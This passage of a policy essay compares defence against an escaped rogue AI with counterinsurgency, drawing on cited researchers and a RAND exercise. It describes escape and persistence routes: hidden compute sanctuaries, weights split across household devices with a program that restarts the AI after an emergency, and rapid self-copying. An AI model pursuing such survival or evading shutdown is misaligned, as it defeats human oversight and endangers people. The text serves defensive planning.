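Even a stable bargain could be bad for people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for people could be less than they had before AI existed. In Mohseni's model, if the AI doesn't care about people, they stay as well off as they were before only if it depends on something they supply or they can seriously harm it. As AI becomes more capable, it may need people less and be harder to harm.

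An outside commission could confirm that the IRA had destroyed its weapons, but nobody could confirm that an escaped AI had deleted every copy of itself. Negotiation therefore cannot end the threat unless people keep enough leverage to deter the AI from breaking its promises.

### Unwatched computers

Insurgents with a willing host country won far more often than those with no sanctuary. For an AI, a sanctuary would be any computer where it could run without anyone noticing or being able to intervene. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks and power among the things an AI needs to survive and operate on a large scale.

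The lesson about denying sanctuary applies strongly to AIs that need many advanced chips. Large data centres are expensive, use a lot of electricity and can't move, so governments can watch them more easily than an army can watch the mountains between Afghanistan and Pakistan. But keeping small models off household devices is much harder, and a large model doesn't have to be running to survive. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could split its weights among many such devices and leave a program that reads the news and restarts the AI once the emergency is over.

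A rogue AI running in a foreign data centre would raise the same legal problem as insurgents' foreign sanctuaries, because one country's police can't simply seize a data centre in another. But governments might cooperate more readily against a rogue AI than against insurgents. Pakistan could expect the Taliban to fight mainly in Afghanistan, but a rogue AI might turn on any country that sheltered it. A government might still refuse to help if it thought it could control the AI, or suspected that an American warning about it was a trick. Players in all four runs of the RAND exercise wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis.

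### Removing copies faster than they return

The rule that a network shrinks only if it loses members faster than it replaces them is arithmetic, so it also applies to AI, but the speed differs. If the number of copies of an AI grew by 10 per cent an hour, it would recover from the removal of 90 per cent of them in about a day.

Defenders would therefore need to stop the copying before removing the copies. They could disconnect the affected networks or fix the software flaw that let the AI in. The closest human parallel is El Salvador's decision to keep soldiers in the gangs' old neighbourhoods.

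Drug gangs have customers whose money attracts new dealers, an advantage a rogue AI lacks. Once the AI's last copy was gone, nothing would replace it unless someone released or built another like it.

### Changing the law in time

States have often changed legal limits that got in their way, as the United States did in 2016 to make it easier to search hacked computers. But such changes can take years, and Salib and Goldstein call it foolish to expect the right ones to appear just when people need them.

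Legislators can adapt the law to rogue AI, but probably not during an attack. They would have to decide beforehand who may disconnect what, on how much evidence and for how long. They would be guessing about an opponent no one has faced, and they might set the wrong rules or create powers that governments use for other purposes.

### Harm, proof and permission

The best-studied argument for rules on harm applies least to AI. Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence drives people to join the rebels for protection or revenge, but a computer wrecked by mistake does not join the rogue AI. Defenders would still have good reasons for restraint, because shutting down power or networks could kill people, make companies less willing to help and cripple the defence. These reasons are stronger the more damage a measure does, so they count heavily against nuclear pulses and hardly at all against deleting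 one malicious program.

Rules of proof are a bigger problem, and human experience is less useful here. Internment in Northern Ireland and mass arrests in El Salvador both relaxed the need for evidence, with opposite effects on violence. Software could make decisions like these about millions of machines at once. Suppose 100 of a million servers contain a rogue AI, and a detector catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. A defender would do enormous damage by wiping every flagged server and much less by pausing them for ten minutes while it checked, so it makes sense to require less evidence for steps that are easy to undo.

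Researchers have hardly studied how much having to get permission before acting hinders defenders in human conflicts. A day's delay seldom decides a war that lasts ten years, but it could matter a great deal against an AI that spreads in hours. Approving a type of action in advance saves time, but the person approving it can't know the details of each case. Someone would have to review the AI defender's actions afterwards and be able to stop it.

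### Nowhere to withdraw to

Foreign powers that lost small wars could usually go home, but people have nowhere to escape a rogue AI on the internet. The closest equivalent to withdrawal is Gruetzemacher's suggestion of leaving some emergency measures in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but keeping networks disconnected. Gruetzemacher considers this unlikely unless the AI has already come close to destroying humanity.

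Being unable to withdraw both helps and hurts a rule-bound defender. People fighting for survival are less likely to tire of a war and give up. But, as Mack argued, they may also question their own side's methods less, so public support for the rules might disappear just when defenders are most tempted to break them.

Policing may be a better guide here than counterinsurgency, because police can't withdraw from the fight against crime. They try to keep crime low enough for people to live with. Societies could probably live with a weak rogue AI, as they already live with botnets, but not with one that kept growing stronger.
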